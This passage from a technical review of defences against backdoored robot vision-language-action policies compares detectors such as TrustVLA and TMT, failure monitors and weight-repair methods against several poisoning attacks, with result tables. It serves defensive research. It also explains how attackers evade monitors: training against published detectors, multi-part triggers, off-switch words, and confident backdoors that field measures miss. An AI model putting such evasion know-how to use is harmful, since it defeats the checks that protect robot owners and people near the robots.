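2. Group them into small candidate regions of at most 16 tokens, about 6% of OpenVLA's image grid.
3. Mask each region in turn and recompute the score.
4. Among the regions that bring the score back below the threshold, choose one that lowers it a lot for its size.
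5. Fill in that region from its surroundings and give the new image to the policy. If no region passes, stop the robot.

Unlike Bera, which erases whatever looks both unusual and prominent, this method masks and recomputes. That helped in a test on BadVLA, where the robot completed 88.4% of triggered runs with the full search, compared with 74.0% when attention alone chose the region.

Without a defence, the robot completed no triggered runs with either backdoor in OpenVLA. The table shows its success rates with TrustVLA, each as a percentage of 500 runs.

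| Suite | BadVLA, no trigger | BadVLA, trigger | INFUSE, no trigger | INFUSE, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 98.2 | 97.6 | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| LIBERO-Object | 99.0 | 90.6 | 98.0 | 97.4 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.8 | 88.6 | 95.0 | 93.4 |
| LIBERO-10 | 92.8 | 84.0 | 92.4 | 86.6 |

The INFUSE policies had already gone through the user's clean fine-tuning, so TrustVLA restored task performance where that defence had failed. It detected 1,989 of 2,000 triggered BadVLA runs and all 2,000 INFUSE runs, and raised no false alarms in 4,000 harmless runs. Most of the remaining failures under BadVLA came from the repair step. When the researchers masked the trigger's true location, average success rose from 90.2% to 96.1%.

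On harmless runs, monitoring added 6 to 21 milliseconds to a policy call of a little over 100 milliseconds.

The method transferred less well to π0.5. With a BadVLA trigger in view, the defended robot completed 82% to 91% of runs on the three suites of shorter tasks but only 60.6% on LIBERO-10, compared with 79.8% there without the trigger. On a real arm, a purple block cut success to 1 run in 30 on each of two tasks. TrustVLA raised this to 15 and 24 runs, close to the 17 and 28 that the backdoored policy completed with no block in view.

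These tests used the same benchmark tasks that supplied the harmless reference runs. The owner also needs enough of those runs. In a separate test on stored internal values, the false-alarm rate fell from 17% with five harmless samples to 2.5% with 40.

### TMT: two predictors trained on harmless runs

*TMT* (October 2026) addresses a harder case, in which the robot receives tasks that were not in the detector's training data. It trains two small networks on harmless runs and raises an alarm if either makes unusually large errors. Detection does not change the policy, although the paper also proposes a way to retrain it.

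One branch examines the tokens that enter the policy's backbone, its large pretrained part. Let X be these tokens, N of them with d numbers each, and let c be the average token from the previous query (a query is one prediction of an action chunk). During training, TMT blends the tokens with noise ε and teaches a network f to predict the direction from tokens to noise:

Z = (1 − t)X + tε

f(Z, t; c) ≈ ε − X

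The noise is at t = 1 here, the reverse of π0's convention. When the robot is running, TMT evaluates f once at t = 0, where the blend contains no noise. Noise averages zero, so the best prediction there is −X, and the score is the mean squared distance from it:

s_M = ‖X + f(X, 0; c)‖² / (N·d)

The network takes X as input, and the correct output is X with its sign changed. If one entry of X is 0.8 and the network returns −0.7, the squared error is 0.01; if it returns −0.2, the error is 0.36. The score therefore shows how well a network trained on familiar tokens can reproduce these tokens.

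The other branch examines the change between layers. If H_ℓ holds the tokens at layer ℓ, the change is

Δ_ℓ = (H_(ℓ+1) − H_ℓ) / σ_ℓ

where σ_ℓ is a fixed scale for that layer. A second network, g, predicts this change from H_ℓ. The score averages the squared errors of the K worst tokens at one chosen layer, ℓ*:

s_D = (1 / (K·d)) · Σ ‖g(H_ℓ*, ℓ*) − Δ_ℓ*‖²

Averaging only the worst tokens keeps hundreds of normal ones from diluting the effect of a small trigger.

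The monitor works because g only approximates the frozen layer. It was learned from harmless inputs and becomes less accurate on inputs unlike them. A high score doesn't show that the backdoor has changed how the layer computes its output, because a frozen layer always turns the same input into the same output. A perfect copy of the layer would predict that output correctly with or without the trigger. Both branches are therefore novelty detectors. The second could still be more useful on a new task if unfamiliar objects change the tokens more than they change the relation between neighbouring layers.

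TMT sets both thresholds using harmless runs kept out of training. For the token branch, it records the highest score in each run, takes the value that 99% of these maxima stay below, and adds a margin based on how much the maxima vary. For the layer branch, it estimates how often a harmless run reaches a score as high as the current one, and raises an alarm if the estimate falls below a preset cutoff.

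### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

In the main test, the detectors learned from harmless runs of three LIBERO-10 tasks and then monitored OpenVLA-OFT on tasks from the remaining seven. In a second test, they learned from harmless runs of all ten tasks. The table gives the detection rate followed by the false-rejection rate, both in percent.

| Detector | BadVLA, unfamiliar | GoBA, familiar | GoBA, unfamiliar | DropVLA, familiar | DropVLA, unfamiliar |
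|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | 100 / 0.57 | 95.4 / 0.6 | 83.43 / 8.57 | 100 / 1.25 | 73.6 / 0 |
| Token branch only | 100 / 0.57 | 95.4 / 0.4 | 0.57 / 1.14 | 100 / 1.25 | 15.2 / 0 |
| Layer branch only | 100 / 0 | 88.8 / 0.2 | 83.43 / 7.43 | 72.0 / 0 | 73.6 / 0 |
| TrustVLA | 100 / 0.57 | 18.6 / 22.2 | 18.0 / 50.86 | 10.0 / 21.88 | 0.4 / 0.4 |

BadVLA is an easy test for this kind of monitor because the attack is designed to push the internal features of triggered images away from those of normal ones. GoBA and DropVLA are more informative tests because their backdoors come from altered demonstrations and are not designed to create that separation.

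TrustVLA did worse than chance on GoBA, flagging more harmless runs than triggered ones. This happened on familiar tasks too, so unfamiliar tasks can't be the whole explanation. GoBA's trigger is also a separate physical box, which *TrustVLA* says it covers. The comparison may be a little unfair because TrustVLA reads the language model's output layer, which OpenVLA uses to choose its actions but OpenVLA-OFT does not. Still, the adapted version detected every BadVLA run on OpenVLA-OFT. TrustVLA's signal therefore seems specific to some backdoors.

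On unfamiliar tasks, TMT's token branch detected nothing that the layer branch missed. It detected 0.57% of GoBA runs, about as many as it falsely rejected. On familiar tasks it did better than the layer branch, which fits the idea that a new task changes the tokens more than it changes the step from one layer to the next.

The percentages match whole numbers of runs if BadVLA and GoBA each had 350 runs of each kind and DropVLA had 250. TMT would then have rejected 30 of 350 harmless GoBA runs, or about one in twelve. If a trigger appears in one run in a thousand, an owner would get about 103 false alarms for every correct one.

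A new owner should expect worse results on unfamiliar tasks than the experiment shows, for two reasons. First, the paper calls the comparison post hoc, which normally means that the researchers settled parts of the analysis after collecting the runs, when the results could influence their choices. Second, TMT can choose which layer to monitor, ℓ*, only after the token branch flags a suspicious run on a familiar task and the layer branch confirms it. It picks the layer where the prediction error was most abnormal in that run. No person has to label the run as malicious.

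The 83.43% detection rate therefore applies only after the attack has occurred once on a familiar task and been noticed. If the first triggered run happens on an unfamiliar task, the owner has not yet chosen a layer and must rely on the token branch, which misses almost every GoBA run on unfamiliar tasks.

Detection delay matters as much as the detection rate. In the runs it detected on unfamiliar tasks, TMT raised its first alarm an average of 0.28 queries after the trigger appeared for GoBA and 5.68 queries after for DropVLA. OpenVLA-OFT usually predicts eight actions per query in LIBERO, so at 20 actions per second these delays are about 0.1 and 2.3 seconds. An alarm after 0.1 seconds leaves time to stop the arm before it reaches the attacker's box, but after 2.3 seconds a gripper that opened when the trigger appeared has already dropped what it was holding.

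TMT also detected 87.67% of GoBA runs on π0.5, with no false rejections, and 83.33% on VLA-Adapter, with a false rejection rate of 0.67%. On a real arm running π0.5, it learned from two pick-and-place tasks and monitored two others. It detected every GoBA run with no false rejections, in what appear to be 60 triggered and 60 harmless runs. Random network distillation, the simple novelty detector that reads only the robot's state, did equally well. The physical test shows that detection can work outside a simulator, but not that it requires access to the policy's internal computation. In the demonstration, the policy picked up a knife instead of a carrot, and a detector can notice this from the arm's position alone if the arm has never moved to that position before.

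### Failure detectors as backdoor detectors

Robotics researchers already build monitors that warn of ordinary failures, and an owner might hope they would also catch a backdoor. These monitors learn from successful runs and need no examples of failure.

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) introduced a failure detector called LogpZO. It trains a flow model to map observations from successful runs to random noise. Given a new observation, it follows the flow to the end and measures the squared length of the result, |Z|². Unfamiliar observations tend to end up farther from zero than familiar ones, which end up looking like ordinary noise. The score depends on the detector's own vector field, which describes observations, and not on the policy's field, which produces the actions.

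Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that a robot can often cope with an unfamiliar scene, so novelty alone causes false alarms. Their detector, FIPER, therefore requires both that recent observations are unfamiliar, as measured by the policy's own image encoder, and that the policy's choice of action is uncertain. FIPER measures this uncertainty by sampling many action chunks from the same observation, sorting the values into bins, and computing their entropy. The entropy is 0 if all the samples fall in one bin, and ln 2, or 0.69, if they split evenly between two.

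This rule suits ordinary failures, but GoBA can break its assumption. A well-trained GoBA policy may reach for the toxic box with little uncertainty, and its samples would then agree. FIPER would classify the scene as unfamiliar but manageable and raise no alarm.

*TMT* tested both detectors on backdoors, but it used only the half of FIPER that detects unfamiliar observations. Adding the other half, the uncertainty condition, at the same threshold could only have removed alarms, so the full version would not have detected more runs. The table again gives detection and false-rejection rates for OpenVLA-OFT, in percent.

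| Detector | BadVLA, familiar | BadVLA, unfamiliar | GoBA, familiar | GoBA, unfamiliar | DropVLA, familiar | DropVLA, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogpZO | 100 / 8.8 | 0 / 2.86 | 99.6 / 11.6 | 0.29 / 41.43 | 93.75 / 20.0 | 10.0 / 40.0 |
| FIPER, observations only | 30.4 / 5.0 | 0 / 1.71 | 69.6 / 3.8 | 5.14 / 1.14 | 100 / 6.88 | 26.0 / 0 |

On familiar tasks, these detectors do detect redirection, and LogpZO catches more GoBA runs than TMT does, though with many more false alarms. They fail on new tasks, where LogpZO flagged 41% of harmless runs in the GoBA test and almost none of the triggered ones, possibly because a harmless run on a new task goes through unfamiliar scenes throughout, while a GoBA run is always the same short job of picking up a box and putting it down. *TMT* suggests that GoBA is hard for detectors of execution problems because its movement is coherent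 and goal-directed. That is probably part of the reason, but BadVLA makes the arm move aimlessly, and both detectors also missed every BadVLA run on unfamiliar tasks.

The results also depend on the policy, so an owner can't assume that a detector that worked on one VLA will work on another. On π0.5, the observation half of FIPER detected 86.67% of GoBA runs on unfamiliar tasks, almost the same share as TMT, with a false-rejection rate of 8%.

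### Attacks these monitors have not faced

Neither An and colleagues' FlowHijack paper nor Xu and colleagues' SilentDrift paper tested a monitor on the policy's internal values, and no other published study appears to have done so for either attack.

Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, rebuilt SilentDrift on SmolVLA, a small flow-matching policy, and applied several detectors to it. But their copy never learned the backdoor, with an attack success rate of 0% on both datasets, so the detection figures for it are uninformative. The detectors also examined only the policy's inputs and predicted actions.

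Syeda and Elmahallawy's own attacks raise a different problem for internal monitors. One attack combines a change in the arm's starting pose with a marker word in the instruction, while a second word switches the backdoor off. Because no part of this trigger is in the image, TrustVLA would have no region to repair and could at best stop the robot. Syeda and Elmahallawy report that a detector of outlying actions flagged this attack in only 1% to 9% of cases, though that figure may include inputs on which the backdoor was switched off. The reported distance between triggered and clean actions was about a tenth of that for State Backdoor, yet the attack produced the intended failing action about two thirds of the time. A separate test for shifts in the distribution of actions easily flagged the attack.

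SilentDrift's trigger appears late in the approach, so with chunks of 50 actions, only one or two queries might include it. An alarm would have to come before the robot carried out the first corrupted chunk. TMT was that fast on GoBA, but not on DropVLA.

TrustVLA and TMT may struggle to detect FlowHijack because they monitor the image-and-language part of the policy. If an inverted cup has nearly the same visual features as an upright one, as An and colleagues argue, the monitors may find little unusual there. The features must differ somewhat, because the action expert gets information about the cup only through that part, but the difference could be smaller than the normal variation between harmless scenes. TMT's result for GoBA on π0.5 shows that TMT can work on a flow-matching policy, but it doesn't settle whether TMT would detect FlowHijack, because GoBA adds a new object to the scene.

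The overlap between normal and malicious vector fields in An and colleagues' plot is only weak evidence that a monitor of the field would fail as well, because a two-dimensional plot can hide a difference that is clear in thousands of dimensions. *TMT* has similar plots of the tokens in its three attacks. Those groups also overlapped, yet the detector caught most of the triggered runs.

An attacker who knows about a monitor can also train against it. *TrustVLA* reports a small test in which the attacker adds a penalty that pushes the detector's features for triggered images towards their normal values. The test used BadVLA on LIBERO-Spatial, with two penalty strengths and 50 runs per condition. TrustVLA detected all 50 triggered runs at each strength and raised no false alarms.

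This result is encouraging but far from conclusive. The researchers applied the penalty only during BadVLA's second training stage, in which the attack normally freezes the layer that gives triggered images their abnormal features. If they kept that layer frozen, the attacker could not change the features that caused the alarm in the first layer. A stronger test would apply the penalty from the start and also train the policy to keep its attention off the trigger. *TrustVLA* does not claim robustness against attackers who manage both.

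*TMT* reports no test of this kind. An attacker who only contributes poisoned demonstrations, as in GoBA, can't add a penalty to another team's training. But the FlowHijack and INFUSE attackers control the training and could train against their own copy of a published detector. FlowHijack already includes such a penalty for the size of the velocities, which barely affected the attack's success.

### Checks on the vector field itself

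Nobody appears to have published a backdoor detector that examines the policy's vector field. The case for one therefore rests on the failure of other defences, mainly the end-point filter and clean fine-tuning in An and colleagues' tests, rather than on evidence that such a detector works.

Two recent papers measure the field, but for other purposes. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) starts from the idea that a confident policy's field points almost straight at one action, so the path from noise to action hardly bends. It measures the bend during ordinary generation, without extra computation, and uses it to detect failures. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) uses the field's divergence, which shows whether nearby paths converge or spread apart. Strong convergence means that the policy is confident, and the paper uses this measure to help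 decide how many actions the robot should carry out before its next observation.

A simple calculation, which is in neither paper, suggests how both measures would perform against FlowHijack. It uses the earlier one-dimensional example, in which the noise is 0, the right action is 0.10, the malicious action is 0.15, and the attack corrupts the field up to τ = 0.4. The bend is the change in velocity at τ = 0.4.

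| Field after τ = 0.4 | Velocity before | Velocity after | Bend | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points at the benign target | 0.15 | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0 |
| Constant benign velocity | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Still malicious | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.05 |

The path bends most when the attack does no harm. If the trigger keeps influencing the field after τ = 0.4, as seems likely, the path runs straight to the wrong action, so there is no bend when the attack does the most harm.

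Divergence has the same blind spot. In one dimension, it is the derivative of the velocity with respect to the current value x. For the field that points at a single target a, v = (a − x) / (1 − τ), this gives

dv/dx = −1 / (1 − τ)

The formula no longer contains the target, so at τ = 0.4 the divergence is −1.67 whether the field leads to 0.10 or to 0.15. Both measures reflect the policy's confidence, and a backdoored policy can be confident in the wrong action. They might still help detect a weakened backdoor if the policy is uncertain between the right action and the attacker's.

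A monitor could instead compare the field with and without a suspicious object in the image, using the same noise each time. FlowHijack constrains the size of the velocities but not their direction, so a difference in direction might reveal the attack. For initial perturbation, that difference would be tiny. In a chunk of 50 actions with seven numbers each, noise of ordinary strength has a total size of about √350, or 18.7. An offset of 0.05 in one coordinate of every action has a total size of 0.05 × √50, or 0.35, which turns the velocity by about one degree.

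Subtracting the two velocities removes the noise and leaves the offset:

(A + δ − ε) − (A − ε) = δ

However, subtracting the two finished action chunks gives the same δ and requires no access to the vector field. Inspecting the field would add information only if the trigger changed the path in a way that the final action did not reveal, and no one has shown that FlowHijack does this. Either comparison would also show a difference for harmless objects, because hiding the bowl the robot is supposed to pick up changes its actions too.

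## Repairing the weights with more than clean data

Clean fine-tuning often fails to remove a backdoor, but a defender who knows the trigger, has a reasonable guess at it, or has a copy of the model from before the attack can repair the weights more directly.

### Training on the trigger itself

Besides its detector, *TMT* proposes a repair for an owner who can reproduce the trigger. The paper calls it self-distillation, because the backdoored policy serves as its own teacher. The owner freezes one copy of the policy (the teacher) and trains a second copy (the student):

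1. Set up two matching scenes, one with the trigger and one without.
2. Show the teacher only the harmless scene and record the action chunk it predicts.
3. Carry out that chunk in both scenes, so that the arm moves the same way in each, and record the new observations.
4. Repeat until the run ends, then train the student to give the teacher's harmless action in both scenes.

The loss has one term for each scene:

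L = average of [ ‖π_s(o, u) − π(o, u)‖² + ‖π_s(õ, u) − π(o, u)‖² ]

Here π is the teacher, π_s is the student and u is the instruction. o is the harmless observation, and õ is the observation at the same moment with the trigger in the scene.

In the two-weight model, y = wx + vt, v is the 5 cm error that the trigger adds. Clean data give no gradient on v, but in the second term of the new loss, t is 1 and the target is x. While w stays at 1, the squared error is v² and its gradient is 2v. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step removes 2% of v, and after 200 steps the gripper misses by less than a millimetre.

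The first term protects the ordinary task. If the object is at 10 cm, the weights w = 0.5 and v = 5 cm put the gripper in the right place when the trigger is present, but 5 cm short when it isn't. Training on triggered scenes alone could produce these weights.

The table shows success rates on the original LIBERO-10 tasks, in percent.

| Attack | Clean, before | Clean, after | Triggered, before | Triggered, after |
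|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0 | 91.8 | 0.0 | 92.2 |
| GoBA | 95.0 | 94.6 | 0.4 | 94.8 |
| DropVLA | 94.0 | 94.4 | 0.0 | 95.5 |

After the repair, the trigger makes almost no difference. With 500 runs per condition, which is common in LIBERO, chance could explain even the largest drop in clean success. No published result for clean fine-tuning of a robot policy shows such a large recovery with so little loss of skill.

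*TMT* calls these results preliminary. The student was apparently trained and tested on the same ten tasks, with the same trigger. The paper also reports no attempt to reactivate the backdoor, so the training may have suppressed it without removing it. In BadVLA, for example, the perception layer might still produce abnormal features that the rest of the policy has learned to handle. Experiments on image classifiers give some reason for optimism, since training on correctly labelled images containing the real trigger was one of the few repairs that resisted reactivation.

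The teacher also limits the repair, because the student copies whatever the teacher does in the supposedly harmless scene, including mistakes. If that scene contains the trigger for a second backdoor, the student learns the attacker's response as the correct one.

### How well the defender must know the trigger

*TMT*'s detector is designed for an owner who has no triggered examples, but its repair requires them. An alarm from the detector could help the owner find the trigger, but the owner can still pick the wrong object. In the paper's demonstration, an eggplant lying on the table triggers a real arm to pick up a knife instead of a carrot. The knife is the more obvious suspect, and an owner who rebuilt the scene with the knife but without the eggplant would see normal behaviour and collect useless training data. Recreating the whole scene from the recorded run would be safer than guessing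 which object matters.

The owner may not need an exact copy of the trigger. In *TabVLA*, an earlier version of the DropVLA work, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) planted the same gripper-opening backdoor with a small red dot in the top-left corner of the image, then changed the trigger at test time. The table shows how often, in percent, the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds for backdoors trained on the dot alone and on the dot plus a word in the instruction.

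| Trigger at test time | Trained on the dot | Trained on the dot and a word |
|---|---|---|
| Original dot, top left | 99.5 | 100 |
| Dot at twice the size | 99.5 | 100 |
| Triangle | 99.5 | 100 |
| Dot at one-fifth opacity | 99.5 | 100 |
| Dot at the bottom right | 85.5 | 100 |
| Dot in the centre | 0.5 | 31.0 |
| Word only, no dot | 0.0 | 1.0 |

An unpoisoned policy scored 3% to 4% on this measure, so the first backdoor did not respond to a dot in the centre. Shape, size and opacity had little effect.

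This tolerance helps a defender who has only a rough idea of the trigger, because a triangle would activate the backdoor just as well as the dot. It also means the repair has to cover more than one version of the trigger. A student trained only with a dot in the top-left corner might still open the gripper for one at the bottom right. *TMT* didn't test changed triggers, so nobody knows how far its repair generalises. Varying the trigger's position and appearance during training would be a sensible precaution, and it is easy when the trigger is a mark that software can paste into recorded images. For a physical trigger such as an inverted cup, the owner would have to record new runs.

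### Subtracting the backdoor from the weights

A known trigger also allows a repair that works in the opposite direction. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, first make the backdoor stronger. They fine-tune the backdoored model θ_b on triggered images that carry the attacker's label, which gives new weights θ_b+t. The difference between the two is the "trigger vector", and they subtract a multiple α of it from the original backdoored weights:

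θ_repaired = θ_b − α(θ_b+t − θ_b)

Suppose this extra training raises v in the two-weight model from 5 to 6 cm. The trigger vector is then 1 cm for v, and subtracting it five times from the original weights brings v to zero. If the training also moves w from 1.00 to 1.02, the same subtraction lowers w to 0.90, and the robot gets worse at its ordinary task. The method therefore works well only if the trigger and the task mostly use different weights.

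Abdelraheem and colleagues used 2,000 triggered examples to repair CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The repair lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from between 91% and 100% to at most 2% for three kinds of trigger on three datasets, and the models kept about 96% of their clean accuracy on average. When the defender didn't know the trigger, the repair used a reconstructed stand-in, and the models still kept more than 90% of their clean accuracy.

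These experiments used image models, and the method would not be straightforward to apply to robots. The owner would need examples of the attacker's behaviour to train on. Recording the backdoored policy's own triggered actions might not be enough, because a policy that predicts continuous values makes no error on its own output, so it learns nothing from it. An attack such as BadVLA, which only makes the arm wander, also has no particular behaviour to demonstrate.

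### Resetting suspicious modules

A defender who doesn't know the trigger might look for the part of the model that holds the backdoor. Zhou and colleagues tried such a defence, ΔW auditing, on INFUSE, their attack that survives fine-tuning. The defence resets a fraction of the model's modules (ΔW stands for a change in weights). Resetting 20% of them lowered the average ASR on OpenVLA from 95.3% to 90.4% and clean success from 95.0% to 93.2%. Solving the normalised ASR formula for the success rate under the trigger gives a rise from about 3% to 6%.

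This is strong evidence against module resets only if the audit reset the modules that held the backdoor, and Zhou and colleagues don't say which modules they reset, how they chose them or what values they restored. They tested resets in steps of 5%, so "module" must mean something smaller than the model's few main parts, perhaps a single layer. INFUSE spreads its backdoor over the image encoder, the language model and the layer between them, so most of the affected layers could have been left unchanged even if every reset was in those parts.

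What the audit compares the weights with matters more than how many modules it resets. If it had looked for the modules that changed most during the user's fine-tuning, it would have picked mainly the action head and the robot-state projector, which INFUSE doesn't poison. If it had restored values from the downloaded base model, it would have put back the poisoned weights. Only a comparison with the base model from before the attack would identify the right modules. An owner who had that copy could reset all of them, but would lose whatever those modules had legitimately learned since.

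Zhou and colleagues suggest that future defences could look for modules that change unusually little during fine-tuning. This is unpromising because they also found that the same modules barely change in an unpoisoned model.

Resetting one part may also leave the rest of a backdoor in place. *VLA-Forget* (2026), a method for removing unwanted behaviour from OpenVLA-style policies, treats the image encoder, the projector and the language-and-action part as three linked sources of such behaviour. Repairing only the vision side may stop the policy from recognising the trigger but leave its tendency to take the harmful action. The method therefore edits all three, but it requires the user to name the behaviour to remove, which the owner of a backdoored policy may not be able to do.

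### Removing hijacked directions

A more precise repair removes particular directions within a layer and keeps the rest of what the layer has learned. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, compare the suspect model's weight changes with those that a little clean training produces. Their method, OrthoPurify, needs the original pretrained weights W_pre and 64 clean examples, but no trigger:

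1. Subtract the pretrained weights from the suspect weights W to get the update ΔW.
2. Fine-tune the pretrained model on the clean examples for eight steps, and compute that update too.
3. In each weight matrix, find the ten main input directions of both updates.
4. Measure the angles between the two sets. An angle near 0° means that both updates use the direction, and one near 90° means that only the suspect update does.
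5. Collect the suspect directions with angles above 50° in a matrix D, and remove their part of the update:

W_repaired = W − ΔW · D · Dᵀ

Suppose clean training changes how a layer responds to features a and b, while the suspect update changes its response to a and c. Both change the response to a, so the method leaves that response as it is. For c, the formula subtracts the suspect update's change, so the layer responds to c as it did in the pretrained model.

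Yang and colleagues tested six attacks on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, two models that answer questions about images and write captions. OrthoPurify lowered the ASR from at least 82% to 0% in all 24 combinations of attack, model and task. Clean fine-tuning left the ASR above 83% for five of the six attacks in the captioning test on LLaVA. It stopped the attack in one Qwen3-VL test, but the model's score on clean questions fell from 83.6 to 8.7.

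These results bear on An and colleagues' untested idea that FlowHijack survives clean fine-tuning because it occupies a few directions that this training doesn't change. In LLaVA, one main direction of the backdoored update was typically more than 70° from the clean directions. Clean fine-tuning and three other repairs left at least 93% of the update's energy (its squared size) along such directions, while OrthoPurify left at most 17%. But a model that kept only those directions rarely gave the attacker's response, so the backdoor also relied on directions it shared with the task.

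An attacker can try to hide a backdoor by keeping the backdoored update close to the clean directions. Yang and colleagues tested this with a training penalty of increasing strength. Up to a certain strength, the backdoor still worked, and OrthoPurify removed it once they lowered the threshold from 50° to 20°. Beyond that strength, the backdoor failed even without a defence. A defender wouldn't know in advance that the lower threshold was necessary, so Yang and colleagues recommend the lowest threshold that preserves normal performance.

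Yang and colleagues didn't test any robot policies. BadVLA on OpenVLA would be a natural first test because its backdoor sits in the layer between the image encoder and the language model, which is the part they concentrate on. FlowHijack also fits the method's assumptions fairly well, since its attacker starts from a public π0 whose original weights the owner can download. INFUSE is a harder case because, if the owner mistakes the tampered base model for the original, ΔW contains only the owner's clean training and the backdoor stays in W_pre, which the method doesn't examine.

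If the 64 clean examples used to repair a general-purpose policy come from one task, directions that the policy uses for its other tasks could look hijacked, and the repair would delete them. Yang and colleagues found that the defence still stopped attacks when the clean examples came from a different task, but a robot may have learned hundreds of skills. A test on a robot would therefore have to measure success on tasks missing from the clean examples.

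### Reconstructing an unknown trigger

Several of these repairs need a trigger, so researchers have long tried to recover one from the model itself. For image classifiers, the best-known method is Neural Cleanse. It takes each class in turn and searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign every image to that class:

minimise: classification error for the chosen class + λ · size of the patch

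The number λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. Making a classifier label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign normally requires changing much of the image. If changing only a few pixels is enough to produce one class and no other, that class is probably the attacker's target, and the patch can stand in for the trigger.

A robot policy outputs a chunk of continuous numbers, so there is no list of classes to search. The attacker's target may also change at every step, as in GoBA, or depend on the correct action, as in FlowHijack's initial perturbation. In policies such as OpenVLA, picking the most likely action token also blocks the gradients that the search relies on.

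Xu and colleagues outlined a detector for TabVLA that tries to get round these problems. It replaces the choice of a token with a weighted average, which restores the gradients. It also does without a target action by comparing the suspect policy with a clean one. The search looks for a small change to the image that makes their actions differ as much as possible:

D = (1/d) · Σ (a_suspect − a_clean)²

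Here d is the number of values in an action. Penalties keep the change small, faint and compact. Xu and colleagues report that preliminary trials did not produce stable reconstructions. They don't know whether better engineering would help or whether the approach is wrong for policies that output actions.

Because this search maximises D, it would probably favour gripper attacks and could easily overlook a near miss like FlowHijack's. If the trigger only flips the gripper command from +1 to −1, the squared difference is 4, and D is 4/7, or 0.57. If it instead shifts one of the seven values by 0.05, D is about 0.0004.

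A large D doesn't prove that a backdoor exists, either. Adversarial patches can change the actions of policies that have no backdoor, and the search could find a patch that happens to work on the suspect policy but not on the clean one. Requiring a clean policy is also demanding, since an owner who had one that could do the same tasks could simply use it. The search may also miss some triggers. An and colleagues use the state of a whole object, such as an open drawer, and a small patch may not reproduce its effect.

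The only measured results on robot policies come from Li and colleagues, who compared their image-cleaning defence, Bera, with two trigger-reconstruction methods from image classification. UNICORN uses one objective to search for many kinds of trigger. BTI-DBF(P) isolates the model's harmless features to find the trigger, then fine-tunes the model. The table shows Li and colleagues' percentages as numbers of trials, over four tasks. They measured recovery, meaning that the robot completed its task despite the trigger, only on DexGraspVLA.

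| Defence | Clean successes, of 240 | Successful attacks, of 240 | Recovered runs, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 204 | 224 | – |
| UNICORN | 179 | 171 | 10 |
| BTI-DBF(P) | 185 | 138 | 22 |
| Bera | 199 | 16 | 89 |

Both methods left most attacks working and made the robot worse at its ordinary tasks. The large checkerboard trigger and the fixed dangerous action should have suited these methods. But Li and colleagues don't explain how they adapted either method to a policy that outputs movements, so another adaptation might work better.

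### When a test finds no response

If a reconstruction fails or a suspected trigger has no effect, the owner takes a risk in concluding that the policy is safe, because a backdoor may require several conditions at once. Syeda and Elmahallawy built one in SmolVLA that responds only when a particular starting pose, a pattern in the camera image and a marker word in the instruction occur together. With all three present, the policy gave the attacker's action in 71% of test frames on one dataset and 63% on the other. With only one or two present, it gave that action in no test frames.

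A tester who had discovered two of the three parts would therefore see the robot behave normally. Trial and error quickly becomes impractical, because 50 candidate objects, poses and words give 50 single tests, 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, before any variation in position or timing.

A different marker word switches the backdoor off even when the pose and the image pattern are present. With that word in the instruction, the attacker's action appeared in none of the test frames, and 91% to 93% of the policy's predictions were close to its normal ones. An investigator who repeats a suspicious run with a slightly different instruction could switch the backdoor off, or fail to switch it on, without noticing. Replaying the recorded images, joint readings and exact instruction would be a better test than rebuilding the scene from memory.

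An incomplete trigger would also defeat *TMT*'s repair. If the owner's "triggered" scene lacks part of the trigger, the backdoored policy already behaves normally there. The second term of the loss then starts close to zero, and the training has no more effect on the backdoor than clean fine-tuning would. TabVLA's joint backdoor, however, worked without its trigger word, so the image alone was enough to train against.

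Syeda and Elmahallawy's results have limits that favour the defender. Their main measure covers only the first step of a predicted chunk, and their demonstration on a physical arm used scripted movements instead of a trained policy. Backdoors designed to require several conditions also sometimes activated without all of them. On one dataset, a simpler backdoor was meant to require both a pose and an image pattern, but it responded to a partial trigger about as often as to the full one. In another variant, with the pose already present, unfamiliar marker words in the same format produced the attacker's action in 10% to 48% of frames. A tester could therefore sometimes find a backdoor without knowing the exact trigger.

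Two simple detectors also flagged the three-part backdoor on both SmolVLA datasets. One repeats the same input, and the other compares the distribution of actions with that of normal actions. But both worked on inputs that already contained the complete trigger, which the owner would still have to find.
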